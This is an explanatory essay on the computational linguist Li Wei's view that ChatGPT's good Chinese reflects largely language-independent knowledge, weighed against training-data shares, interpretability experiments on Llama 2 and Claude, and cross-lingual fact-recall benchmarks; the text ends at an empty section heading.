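# Li Wei on cross-lingual transfer and language-independent knowledge in large language models

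## Li Wei and what he noticed about ChatGPT's Chinese

Li Wei (李维) is a computational linguist who writes about large language models, mostly in Chinese and under the pen name 立委. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write new text. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Mackenzie (2023) reported in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧* that many users thought it had passed the Turing test, in which a machine must persuade people in conversation that it is human.

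Li observed that ChatGPT handled Chinese well although little of its training text was Chinese. He attributed this to such models learning meanings that are largely independent of any one language. Researchers use the term cross-lingual transfer for the wider phenomenon, in which a model applies in one language what it learned from text in another. The extent of this transfer matters to anyone building a model for a language other than English, because the builder does not need to supply again any knowledge that transfers from English.

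### A career in hand-written grammar

Li earned a doctorate in linguistics at Simon Fraser University in Canada in 2001 and later became chief scientist at NetBase, a Californian company that mined social media for opinions about brands. SFU's *Leveraging Linguistics* (2015), an account of a talk he gave to students there, lists Coca Cola, Pizza Hut and Taco Bell among NetBase's clients. His work on Chinese grammar dates back to a 1989 report on Chinese dependency syntax (which word in a sentence depends on which) for DLT, a machine-translation project at the Dutch firm BSO. He is not the applied linguist Li Wei of University College London. dblp's *Wei Li 0176*, a bibliography page for a researcher at Baidu, lists the NetBase scientist among many others with the same name.

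The clearest example of his method is a paper on Chinese social media that he wrote with two NetBase colleagues for 海外学人's *大数据专刊* (2013), a special issue on big data from an association of Chinese scientists in the United States. Their system parsed each sentence to find its grammatical structure, then used rules to extract who felt what about which brand. To show why parsing was needed, they gave the sentence 谷歌比雅虎强老鼻子啦, roughly "Google beats Yahoo by a mile". Many systems of the time treated a text as a bag of words and judged it by its positive and negative vocabulary. Such a system would find one word of praise and two companies, but without the grammar it would have no good way to tell which company was being praised.

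The drawback is that someone has to develop the rules for each language. NetBase's English system had been in use longest and had the most rules, and the Chinese one was still catching up. In one test on fifteen brands, including iPhone, Toyota and the liquor maker Moutai, the team sent each extracted opinion to four anonymous judges and counted a verdict only when at least three agreed. Precision, the share of extracted opinions that were right, was 85.7%. When the team loosened some rules, precision fell to 79.6%, but coverage, on the team's own relative measure, rose from 2.8% to 14.5% for positive opinions and from 1.5% to 5.8% for negative ones. A separate paper in the same issue covered the problems specific to Cantonese. Two years later, SFU still described linguists as essential to multilingual applications because social media are global.

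Li and his co-authors also argued that information worth having never exists in a single copy. Because many people repeat it in different words, they wrote, a system that misses two mentions out of three will still catch it if it can process enough text. They were thinking of opinions about brands. With ChatGPT, the question became whether the same holds when the different wordings are in different languages.

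Judging from his earlier work in linguistics, Li Wei must have found ChatGPT's Chinese odd. The model had no Chinese parser or hand-written Chinese grammar. It had learned Chinese the same way it learned English, from text, and most of that text was English.

### How a model learns a language

Engineers call the first and largest stage of training pretraining. A program cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes: a token may be a word, part of a word, a character or even part of a character. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that really did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little, so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over the whole collection. For a text of N tokens, the quantity that training pushes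 down is the average

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. A confident right guess adds almost nothing to the sum, and a confident wrong guess adds a lot.

In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么*, Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025), a linguist at the University of Macau, separates two results of this exercise. The text is fluent, meaning grammatical, and coherent, meaning that its content fits together. Yuan holds that coherence is possible because ordinary sentences carry a good deal of information about the world. From enough sentences containing "table" or "hungry", a model can learn how people deal with objects and sensations.

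Now suppose that a fraction s of the tokens is Chinese and that all the rest is English. The average splits into two parts:

L = s · L(Chinese) + (1 − s) · L(English)

The fraction s is the Chinese share of the training data. If s is 2%, English carries 49 times the weight of Chinese. No term in the formula requires a connection between the languages, and nobody tells the model that 水 and "water" mean the same thing. If the model had kept the two languages separate, its Chinese would have been about as good as that of a model trained only on the Chinese 2% of the data, and one would have expected it to speak haltingly and know little in Chinese.

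Yuan's distinction helps clarify what is surprising here. Fluency in Chinese has to come mostly from Chinese text, since English text doesn't show where a Chinese sentence puts its particles. The amount of Chinese text may be enough to explain that fluency, because even a small share of a huge collection is a lot of text. Two percent of a trillion tokens would be 20 billion, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. But if ChatGPT could explain in Chinese something that its training data covered almost only in English, the amount of Chinese text would not account for it, and something like Li's explanation would be needed. Good Chinese prose is therefore weaker evidence for his view than correct Chinese answers on subjects that Chinese text seldom covers.

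Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan University, describes two stages that follow pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. It is then trained with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model it had trained to follow instructions and give detailed responses. These later stages use far less text than pretraining, so ChatGPT must have learned most of its Chinese during pretraining.

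### How much of the text was Chinese

OpenAI did not publish the mix of languages in ChatGPT's data, and Xu remarked that the company had kept many technical details to itself. *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要*, a Taiwan FactCheck Center article based on an interview with the computer scientist Tsai Tzong-han (蔡宗翰), puts simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, at only 2% of the data. Text in the traditional script, used in Taiwan, made up even less, and the overwhelming majority was English. The 2% figure is a rough indication, since it did not come from OpenAI.

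It also matters what one counts. English puts spaces between words and Chinese does not, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces will take a whole Chinese clause for a single word. Li's sentence about Google and Yahoo makes a convenient test, because another NetBase paper in the 海外学人 issue has a close English counterpart, "Google is a lot better than Yahoo". Take these two sentences as a tiny training collection, leaving out the final full stops:

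| Unit of counting | Chinese sentence | English sentence | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces between spaces | 1 | 7 | 12.5% |
| Characters, including spaces | 10 | 33 | 23% |
| Words as a linguist would divide them | 6 | 7 | 46% |
| Bytes of storage | 30 | 33 | 48% |

The last row follows from UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, which uses three bytes for a Chinese character and one for an English letter. Counting tokens would give another figure, depending on how the model splits Chinese text. So the same two sentences are one-eighth or nearly half Chinese, depending on the unit. A published share based on word counts may well understate the amount of Chinese several times over. But the puzzle remains, because even if 2% were too low by a factor of four, there would still be more than eleven times as much English as Chinese.

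### How good the Chinese was

In an early evaluation, *ChatGPT 中文性能测评与风险应对*, Zhang, Li and Li tested ChatGPT in Chinese on four tasks with nine datasets. One task was sentiment analysis, Li Wei's own field, which means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. They compared ChatGPT with two large models from Chinese companies on datasets of customer reviews, using ChnSentiCorp for the comparison with WeLM and EPRSTMT for the one with Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. ChatGPT's results did not differ much from those of the Chinese models.

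This is a respectable result for a system that had learned mostly from English, but Li's 2013 paper gives a good reason not to conclude too much from it. He and his co-authors pointed out that reviews are easy to classify because people writing about a narrow field praise and complain in a small, fairly fixed vocabulary, so even a simple keyword classifier can do well. They thought it was much harder to classify short posts, to handle text on all subjects at once, or to match an opinion to the right company. A model can also label a hotel review correctly with almost no knowledge of the world. Closed-book questions, which are factual questions that a model must answer from memory without a document or search, require more of that knowledge and are closer to what Li's explanation is about.

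Early reports were less favourable about ChatGPT's factual answers in Chinese. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center article, GPT could answer questions very accurately in English but was less reliable in Chinese. Tsai also complained that ChatGPT's language had no Taiwanese flavour and that it did not understand local conditions. He had a stake in the matter, as he led the modelling group for TAIDE, a language model that Taiwan's science council launched in April 2024 as a local alternative. A model would be expected to know little about Taiwan if its training text contained little about it, since transfer cannot supply knowledge that is missing from every language. It is a bigger problem for Li's view if a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese, because the model then has the knowledge but fails to use it when asked in Chinese.

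TAIDE itself is evidence for the other side. Tsai's team trained it in four days, starting from Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta that had been trained mainly on English. Tsai rated it close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at translating between Chinese and English, writing letters and articles, and summarising. Four days is very little time to teach a model a language from nothing, so much of TAIDE's ability probably came from Llama 3. But the rating is the project leader's own. Translation and summary also mostly test whether a model can rework text that the user provides, so they show little about what it can recall in Chinese.

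OpenAI has since added a note to its 2022 announcement saying that ChatGPT has evolved substantially, and by 2026 people were complaining about other things. In *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, Wilkins draws on reporting by Wired to describe conversational habits that he finds even more annoying in Chinese than in English. A speaker quoted under the headline blames repetition, which happens because "we" have no way to say that good writing stops being good once it has appeared ten times. English-speaking users already knew this fault of style from ChatGPT's English.

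## The argument that a model's knowledge does not depend on language

Li's observation concerns ChatGPT's answers, while his conclusion concerns what goes on inside the model. Several steps lie between them. What follows is a reconstruction of those steps and not Li's own wording:

1. ChatGPT's training text contained little Chinese.
2. ChatGPT nevertheless gives correct answers in Chinese on matters that it can have read about only in other languages.
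3. So it must store what it knows in a form that a question in Chinese can reach.
4. So a language is only a surface, and the meaning beneath it is common to all languages.

Most of the weight rests on premise 2, and the difficult word in it is "only". Nobody outside OpenAI can search the training text to check that a fact never appeared there in Chinese. But one can estimate how likely that is. Suppose that the training text mentions a fact n times, that a share s of the text is Chinese, and that each mention has the same chance s of being in Chinese. The chance that at least one mention is Chinese is then 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ:

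| Mentions of the fact in all languages | Chinese share 0.1% | Chinese share 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

The assumption is crude, because Chinese text covers Beijing more than a town council in Vermont, and a model often needs more than one mention to remember something. Still, a good answer in Chinese about Shakespeare or black holes clearly proves very little, since there must have been plenty of Chinese text about both. Li's own point from 2013, that worthwhile information never exists in a single copy, weakens his argument here, because the more often people repeat a fact, the more likely it is that some of them did so in Chinese. Premise 2 therefore needs facts that are obscure and that the model could not have guessed. If someone asks in Chinese which side of the road people drive on in a small Welsh village, the model only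 has to know which side people drive on in Britain.

If premise 2 is true, step 3 is a fairly safe inference, because something must connect the English text to the Chinese answer. Step 4 is a much bigger jump. A Chinese chemist who studied in England may remember her subject in English and translate as she speaks. She can then answer questions in Chinese even though her knowledge is not neutral between the two languages.

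### Why training might lead to shared meaning

Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, which raises the question of why a model would learn meanings. Yuan contrasts the Chinese room with Plato's cave. In the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who understands no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by following a rule book. In Plato's cave, prisoners see only shadows on a wall and have to work out from them what the world is like. Yuan thinks large language models are closer to the cave, because they can rebuild an approximate model of the world from descriptions of it.

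In the cave image, Chinese and English sentences about hunger are different shadows of the same thing, and a model that has learned about that thing can use what it learned to predict both. Storing a fact once also takes less room than storing it once per language, which matters because a model has a fixed number of internal values to hold everything it learns.

But this reasoning doesn't cover the case Li's argument needs, a fact that occurs in the training text in English but never in Chinese. Sharing lowers the model's error on Chinese text only when that text calls for the shared knowledge. Being able to recall an English-only fact in Chinese doesn't help the model predict any Chinese sentence in the training text, so training never directly rewards this ability. If the model has it anyway, it is a by-product of how the model learned to handle facts that occur in both languages. That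 may well happen, but it doesn't follow from the way training works.

### The interlingua of machine translation

The idea that a common meaning underlies all languages is older than neural networks, and Li encountered an engineering version of it early on. In 1989 he described Chinese syntax for DLT, a Dutch project that translated through an interlingua, a neutral code between the source and target languages. DLT's interlingua was a modified form of Esperanto. An interlingua is attractive partly because it reduces the number of programs needed. Translating directly among ten languages requires a system for each of 90 directions (10 × 9), but with an interlingua it requires only 20 programs, ten that translate into the code and ten that translate out of it.

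An interlingua must preserve every distinction that any of the languages might need. Chinese has separate words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟), and so does Japanese. Esperanto, whose vocabulary comes mostly from European languages, has the single word *frato*. A system that turns 哥哥 into *frato* loses whether the brother is older or younger, so it cannot choose the right Japanese word. The engineers can add "elder" to the code, but only if they foresee the need. An interlingua meant to be neutral can therefore favour the languages its designers knew best.

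Neural translation systems, which learn from examples of translated sentences, did away with the hand-made code. According to AIhub's *Learning an artificial language for knowledge sharing in multilingual translation* (2022), a single system that covers many languages can also let them benefit from one another, which helps most where translated sentences are scarce. To do this, the system has to capture what the languages have in common, but most commonly used systems had no explicit mechanism to encourage that. The next-token training behind ChatGPT has no such mechanism either, so if ChatGPT has something like an interlingua, it developed without anyone designing it.

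The comparison with an interlingua is helpful if not taken too literally. A linguist could read and correct DLT's Esperanto, whereas a language model's internal representations are long lists of numbers, one for each token, which the model revises over many layers of calculation. These lists can include a brother's age along with the rest of the meaning, even where English has no single word for the combination. They can also overlap between languages to any degree, so a model may have an interlingua for some subjects and hardly any for others.

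### Three claims in one

Nobody disputes that models can work in many languages. Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe such models as able to understand and generate language across linguistic boundaries. But someone who adds that a model's knowledge is independent of language may mean any of three things:

- Languages share internal representations, so that a sentence and its translation put the model into similar states.
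- The model can recall in one language a fact that it learned in another.
- The shared representations are neutral, meaning that they are no closer to English than to Chinese or any other language.

An imaginary example shows how shared representations can exist without shared recall. A weekly paper in Vermont reports that the Harlow Bridge reopened in 1911 after a flood. A few local history pages repeat this in English, but nobody writes about it in Chinese. A user asks a model 哈洛桥是哪一年重新开放的 ("In what year did the Harlow Bridge reopen?"). The model may well represent 桥 much as it represents "bridge", and 重新开放 much as it represents "reopen". It correctly identifies that the question is about a bridge and that the answer should be a year, but it gives the wrong year, 1923.

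The name probably caused the error. In training, the model learned to connect 1911 with the English tokens for "Harlow Bridge". The characters 哈洛 are one of several ways to imitate the sound of "Harlow" in Chinese, and the training data never used them for this bridge. Poor Chinese prose cannot explain the error, because the correct answer is four digits that are the same in both languages. A tester could ask again in Chinese but leave the name in English letters. If the model then answers 1911, the Chinese spelling of the name caused the error. If it still fails, but answers correctly when the whole question is in English, then its recall of the date depends on the language around the name.

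A model can also recall a fact across languages without storing it in a language-neutral form. It might turn the Chinese question into something close to English, find the date there and turn the result back into Chinese. To the user, this would look the same as a neutral store of meanings. A company that wants a Chinese chatbot to know about bridges in Vermont need not care which of the two it has, unless going through English distorts ideas that English expresses badly, as Esperanto's *frato* distorts ideas about brothers.

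Li's observation is about answers, so it bears most directly on recall. Shared representations are a plausible explanation of successful recall, but there are others, as the example of the chemist who translates in her head shows. His conclusion that the meanings are largely independent of any one language also requires a good deal of neutrality. Good answers in Chinese are not evidence for or against that neutrality, and only measurements inside a model could settle the question.

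### A small share of a very large collection

The simplest rival explanation is that ChatGPT read a lot of Chinese after all. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and later developed into ChatGPT, trained on 300 billion tokens. Suppose that only 0.1% of them were Chinese, a twentieth of the share that the Taiwan FactCheck Center article gives for ChatGPT:

0.001 × 300,000,000,000 = 300,000,000

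That makes 300 million tokens of Chinese. GPT-3's tokenizer often uses two or three tokens for one Chinese character, so that might be 100 to 150 million characters. Someone who read 300 characters a minute for two hours every day would need more than eleven years to read 150 million.

This estimate is rough for several reasons. If the 0.1% is a share of words, it understates the amount of Chinese. Training draws on some collections more heavily than others, so a language's share of the stored text can differ from its share of the text used in training. Tokens also do not match any unit a Chinese reader would recognise. Zhan Weidong (詹卫东, 2023), a linguist at Peking University, listed this mismatch first among the four things he set out to examine in *如何评估机器的语言能力*, an essay on how to evaluate a machine's command of language. Finally, GPT-3 is not ChatGPT, and a share of 2% would give 6 billion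 tokens.

Even so, Li has to concede that eleven years of daily reading is enough to account for fluency and, for the reason given in the table above, for many of the well-known facts. But he can reply that 300 million tokens is still only a thousandth of the model's training text, far too little to explain ChatGPT's knowledge in Chinese if it nearly matched its knowledge in English.

Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, complained that ChatGPT could not handle Taiwan's languages other than Mandarin, which have very little text to train on. It replied in Cantonese while telling the user that this was the language requested. What the model had learned about the world from English did not help, because it lacked the words to express it. This is compatible with Li's view, which allows that each language's surface forms have to be learned separately. But it does mean that shared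 meaning is of no use to a speaker until the model has seen some minimum amount of text in that speaker's language, and Mandarin may have been above that minimum.

### Foreign text in "English" collections

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) examined a more extreme version of Li's puzzle. A number of models that developers had presented as trained only on English transferred surprisingly well to other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer searched the common English training collections and found a significant amount of foreign text. It made up less than 1% of the data, which is within the error rate of good language-detection programs, so filtering would not reliably have removed it. In collections of this size, it still came to hundreds of millions of tokens. They concluded that no model trained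 at scale is truly monolingual.

They also found that the models' performance in a language was strongly correlated with the amount of pretraining text in that language. This is a difficulty for Li's argument, because if nearly everything a model knows were available in every language, one might expect a little text in a language to be enough to give access to that knowledge, and further text to make little difference.

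The correlation has two possible readings, though. More Chinese text could give a model more facts in Chinese, which would make shared knowledge unnecessary. Or it could make the model better at connecting Chinese words with things it already knows from English. On both readings, performance rises with the amount of text. They differ only over facts that the Chinese text does not contain, which brings the argument back to premise 2 and the Harlow Bridge. Li can therefore accept Blevins and Zettlemoyer's finding and still hold that knowledge transfers between languages, but not that it transfers without the help of Chinese text. The word "independent" is too strong if access to the knowledge improves with every additional batch of Chinese.

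### Translations in the training text

Parallel text, the same content in two languages, could have taught ChatGPT directly how Chinese and English correspond. The web has a lot of it, including bilingual company sites, subtitles, dictionaries, language lessons, and articles that give an English term in brackets after the Chinese one. Engineers who want a model to translate often add such text to its training data, but training data taken from web pages will contain some of it anyway.

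Training rewards a model for translating when the original text appears earlier in the same document. For example, from the Chinese context alone, a model might give the correct next word a probability of 0.01, for a penalty (−log p, with natural logarithms) of 4.6. If it can also use the English original a few lines above, it might raise the probability to 0.5, which lowers the penalty to 0.7. A few such passages are enough to make it worthwhile to learn that 水 corresponds to "water".

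Li considers the explanation based on parallel text largely compatible with shared representations. Translators have never covered every fact that appears in English. If a model learns from subtitles and dictionaries how English and Chinese words match, and then answers in Chinese about something nobody ever translated, it has still transferred knowledge from English to Chinese. Parallel text would then be the cause of the shared representations.

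He does have to give up the version of his view in which a model learns the common meaning by itself, simply because all languages describe one world. The model may have learned it from human translations. If so, sharing would be weakest for subjects and languages that translators have neglected. Much of the parallel text available for Chinese is probably paired with English, so a model that learned from it might well end up with an English-centred representation.

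### Chinese added after pretraining

Some of the example answers OpenAI used to tune ChatGPT may have been in Chinese. For InstructGPT, there were tens of thousands of examples. Even on the unrealistic assumption that all of them were in Chinese, 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each would total 25 million tokens, a twelfth of the 300 million calculated for GPT-3. That is too little to have supplied general knowledge of the world in Chinese, so Li's answer is strong on this point.

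But it could have changed how the model used the knowledge it already had. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question in Chinese with more questions, or switch to English. Training on Chinese questions with good Chinese answers would teach it to answer, and to do so in Chinese. So some of what impressed people about ChatGPT may have come from training it to answer questions, using knowledge that earlier models also had but didn't display.

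A larger amount of Chinese training text is harder to rule out. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI could have continued pretraining on billions of tokens of new text with a much higher share of Chinese. Li's argument cannot exclude this possibility, because its first premise is about training data that OpenAI never described. Defending the argument requires evidence from models whose developers disclosed their training data.

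## What experiments show about shared meaning and shared facts

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is an example of Li's puzzle for which the figures are known. English made up 89.70% of its two trillion training tokens and Chinese only 0.13%, or about 2.6 billion tokens, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Several of the experiments below use Llama 2 because anyone can download it, which lets researchers read and change the numbers inside the model while it runs.

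### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by the company. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, which it had to complete with the opposite of "small". To trace how the model produced its answer, they built a more readable stand-in for part of it, made of 30 million "features", units that each become active on a recognisable theme, such as smallness or an opening quotation mark in a Chinese text.

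The stand-in took much the same route in all three languages. Features for smallness and oppositeness together activated features for largeness. Meanwhile, other features registered the language of the sentence and steered the output towards "large", *grand* or 大. This was only a hypothesis about the real model, so the team tested it by changing the real model's activity partway through the calculation:

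| What the team suppressed | What they put in its place | What the model then gave |
|---|---|---|
| Oppositeness | Sameness of meaning, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Smallness | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt | A different language | The opposite of "small" in the different language |

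The swaps of meaning matter most for Li's view, because when the team put features from an English sentence into a Chinese sentence, the model produced a Chinese word. But the team had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength for this to happen. Of the 27 features in the multilingual part of the route, 20 were active in all three languages, and only 10 had much influence on the answer in all three. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

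To test more than a single sentence, the team took paragraphs on many subjects, along with their French and Chinese translations. They measured the overlap between two versions by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, pairs whose languages use different scripts.

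Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap grows as the text gets longer. In English paragraphs and their French translations, the last sentences usually overlapped more than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences usually overlapped less, which suggests that the growth reflects meaning. They present this as a preliminary result. If it holds, a short factual question helps a model less than a long conversation does in reaching whatever the languages share.

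### Moving a concept between prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied internal states directly from one prompt to another in the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt began with five worked examples.

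The team ran the "book" prompt and copied the internal state at its last token after a certain layer. They pasted it into the same place in the "lemon" prompt and let the model finish. The answer depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 11, the model gave 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese, as it would have done anyway.
- From about layer 12 to layer 16, it gave *limone*, "lemon" in Italian.
- After that, it gave *libro*, "book" in Italian.

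So in the middle range the copied state already carried the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. The team could also change the concept and keep the language by copying the states at the word to be translated, from a given layer onwards. The model then gave "book" in Chinese.

Even this leaves open whether the concept is common to all languages. The model might have a German version of "book" and a separate procedure for turning German into Chinese. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several languages. Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l. The average over k languages is then

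(1/k) · Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) · Σ lᵢ

The team averaged the model's internal representations of a concept over prompts whose input words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This made the model more likely to give the right Chinese word, and the same was true of the largest Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Aya 23 and the Chinese model Qwen 1.5. Averaging preserves the concept and blurs only the language-specific parts. If each language had its own version of the concept, the model should not have been able to use the average.

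This is strong evidence for shared representations, at least of simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Their result also does not settle the third claim, because c could be common to all languages and still lie closer to English than to Chinese.

### Reading words out of the layers

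Wendler and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to look for English inside Llama 2. A model normally converts its internal state into next-token probabilities only after the last layer. But the state has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply that final step early and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

The team used prompts with only one sensible next word. In one, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then *fleur*, for which the answer is 花, "flower". They chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens in Llama 2, so that they could directly compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words.

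In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, no sensible word appeared in the first 40. The English word was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers. "Flower" therefore appeared in the intermediate layers when the model translated *fleur* to 花, even though neither the question nor the answer contained English. The pattern was similar when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

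Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. On this view, the model does not translate the text into English, process it in English and translate back. They prefer it partly because most of the internal state in those layers pointed in directions that have little effect on the next token. The logit lens does not show what those directions encode, which may include the context and the language of the answer.

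A toy calculation shows how the lens can give English when the model has not chosen an English word. To score a word, the model multiplies its internal state by the word's own list of numbers, position by position, and adds up the products. Let the state be (2, 0). The first number measures how much the concept is that of a flower, and the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese. Let "flower" be (3, 1) and 花 be (2, −1):

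Score of "flower" = 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6

Score of 花 = 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 4

A word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so "flower" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as 花. This is because the English word has a stronger link to the concept, not because the state itself is biased towards English. One would expect the stronger link after training on almost 700 times as much English as Chinese.

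The two readings would differ for a word like 哥哥, "elder brother", because a concept near "brother" could preserve the fact that he is older, which the English word leaves out. Words like "flower" can't distinguish the two readings because they have close equivalents across languages.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred view. They had four models write whole sentences and checked with the logit lens how often the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model first. For Mandarin, these were the shares:

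| Model | Share of Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|
| Aya 23 (35B) | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 55% |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 69% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 71% |

Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but most grammatical words in Aya and Llama did not. Aya, trained on 23 languages, relied on English least.

Their other experiment is stronger evidence, since the logit lens can mislead in the way just described. They subtracted one internal state from another, such as the state for "hate" from the state for "love", and added the difference to the model's state as it wrote, which pushes the text towards the chosen topic. If the space were neutral between languages, a difference computed from Dutch or Chinese sentences should work about as well as one from English. The English ones generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. This is good evidence of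 a bias towards English, but it could also mean that the models represent English text with less noise, since Dumas and colleagues improved their results just by averaging noise away.

Not every model has English at its centre. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese questions to Llama 2 and to a small version of BLOOM, a model whose training text was only 31.3% English. They found that English dominated the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2, while BLOOM had a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other Latin-script languages. The centre of the shared space therefore seems to depend on the training text.

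*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini answered questions consistently better in the original language than in English translation. If the models did all their processing in English, translating the questions first should have done no harm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found genuinely multilingual features, but these had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages, which makes English the default output. On this evidence, Li is right about shared meaning, but "independent of any one language" goes too far for models trained mostly on English.

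### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

The Harlow Bridge example required facts that are available in one language and missing from another. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) assembled questions about such facts in *ECLeKTic*. They looked for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve language editions and had at least 100 views in 2023. One is about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They made 384 questions from these articles, 35 of them from Chinese articles, and translated each into the other eleven languages. Human annotators checked the questions and the translations.

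Models had to answer from memory. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model was right both in the original language and in the language of the question. The transfer score leaves out the facts that the model did not know in the original language:

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
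| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |

When the language changed, the best models failed to recall about a third of the facts they could recall in the original language. Script made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it could recall in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Direction mattered too, with transfer averaging 78.6% out of Hindi and 59.6% into it.

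The scores probably overstate transfer in some cases. A missing Wikipedia article doesn't prove that the training text had nothing on the subject in that language. Some answers are also easy to guess. For example, one of the German questions is which country AFN Bremerhaven was in, and a model can answer it from the name of the German port without having been trained on any text about AFN.

Ruling out such leaks requires controlling the training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) did this with English and Persian. The researchers continued a model's training after removing all Persian text about the subjects of their questions, so it could have learned the facts only from English. Its transfer score in Persian was 39.9%, compared with the 26.0% they would expect without transfer. That is about a fifth of the way from 26.0% to a perfect score.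 The researchers conclude that some knowledge crosses over but most does not. This is a single experiment, and it tested Persian rather than Chinese, but of the experiments here it comes closest to directly testing premise 2 in Li's argument, and it supports him only weakly.

### Where recall goes wrong

A model can answer wrongly because it fails to retrieve a fact or because it fails to express a fact it has retrieved. Wang and colleagues found the second kind of failure in Llama 2. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"). The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, so the model had retrieved the right city but failed to express it in Chinese.

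They tested Llama 2 on 2,619 facts in twelve languages and found the same pattern, on average, when it answered wrongly. The correct answer became more probable in the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it near the end. To correct this, they replaced the last layers with a simple formula fitted to correct answers. Accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08%, which removes only about a sixth of the errors, so the rest must have other causes or need a better repair. Many of the facts were also well known, and Llama 2 had probably read about Ottawa in Chinese.

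The ECLeKTic hint results suggest that the model has trouble connecting the question with the fact. Without hints, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3%. The score rose to 70.0% when Goldman and colleagues told it which language the fact came from, and to 75.8% with the title of the source article. When they gave it the article itself, in the original language, the score was 96.0%. The model could evidently understand the question and the foreign text, but it had difficulty finding the fact in memory, which the title made easier.

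In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) take a more hopeful view of the missing facts. They repeatedly asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and other models the same questions, including when Kreeda Bharti, the subject of a Hindi article, was established. Answers in other languages scattered around the correct date, 1992. If the models could access the fact only in Hindi, those answers should have been random guesses over many centuries.

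A model asked in Chinese about the Harlow Bridge might answer 1911, the correct year, 40% of the time and each of six wrong years 10% of the time. It would be wrong most of the time, but the most common of a hundred answers would almost certainly be right. Piratla and colleagues estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic cases are of this kind, with the same central answer in both languages but less confidence in one. Averaging several answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. The 90% estimate seems high given that modest gain, and it relies on a numerical measure of how similar the answers are. Still, the finding means that a wrong answer in Chinese is weak evidence that the model cannot access the knowledge.

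### Whether the gap has narrowed

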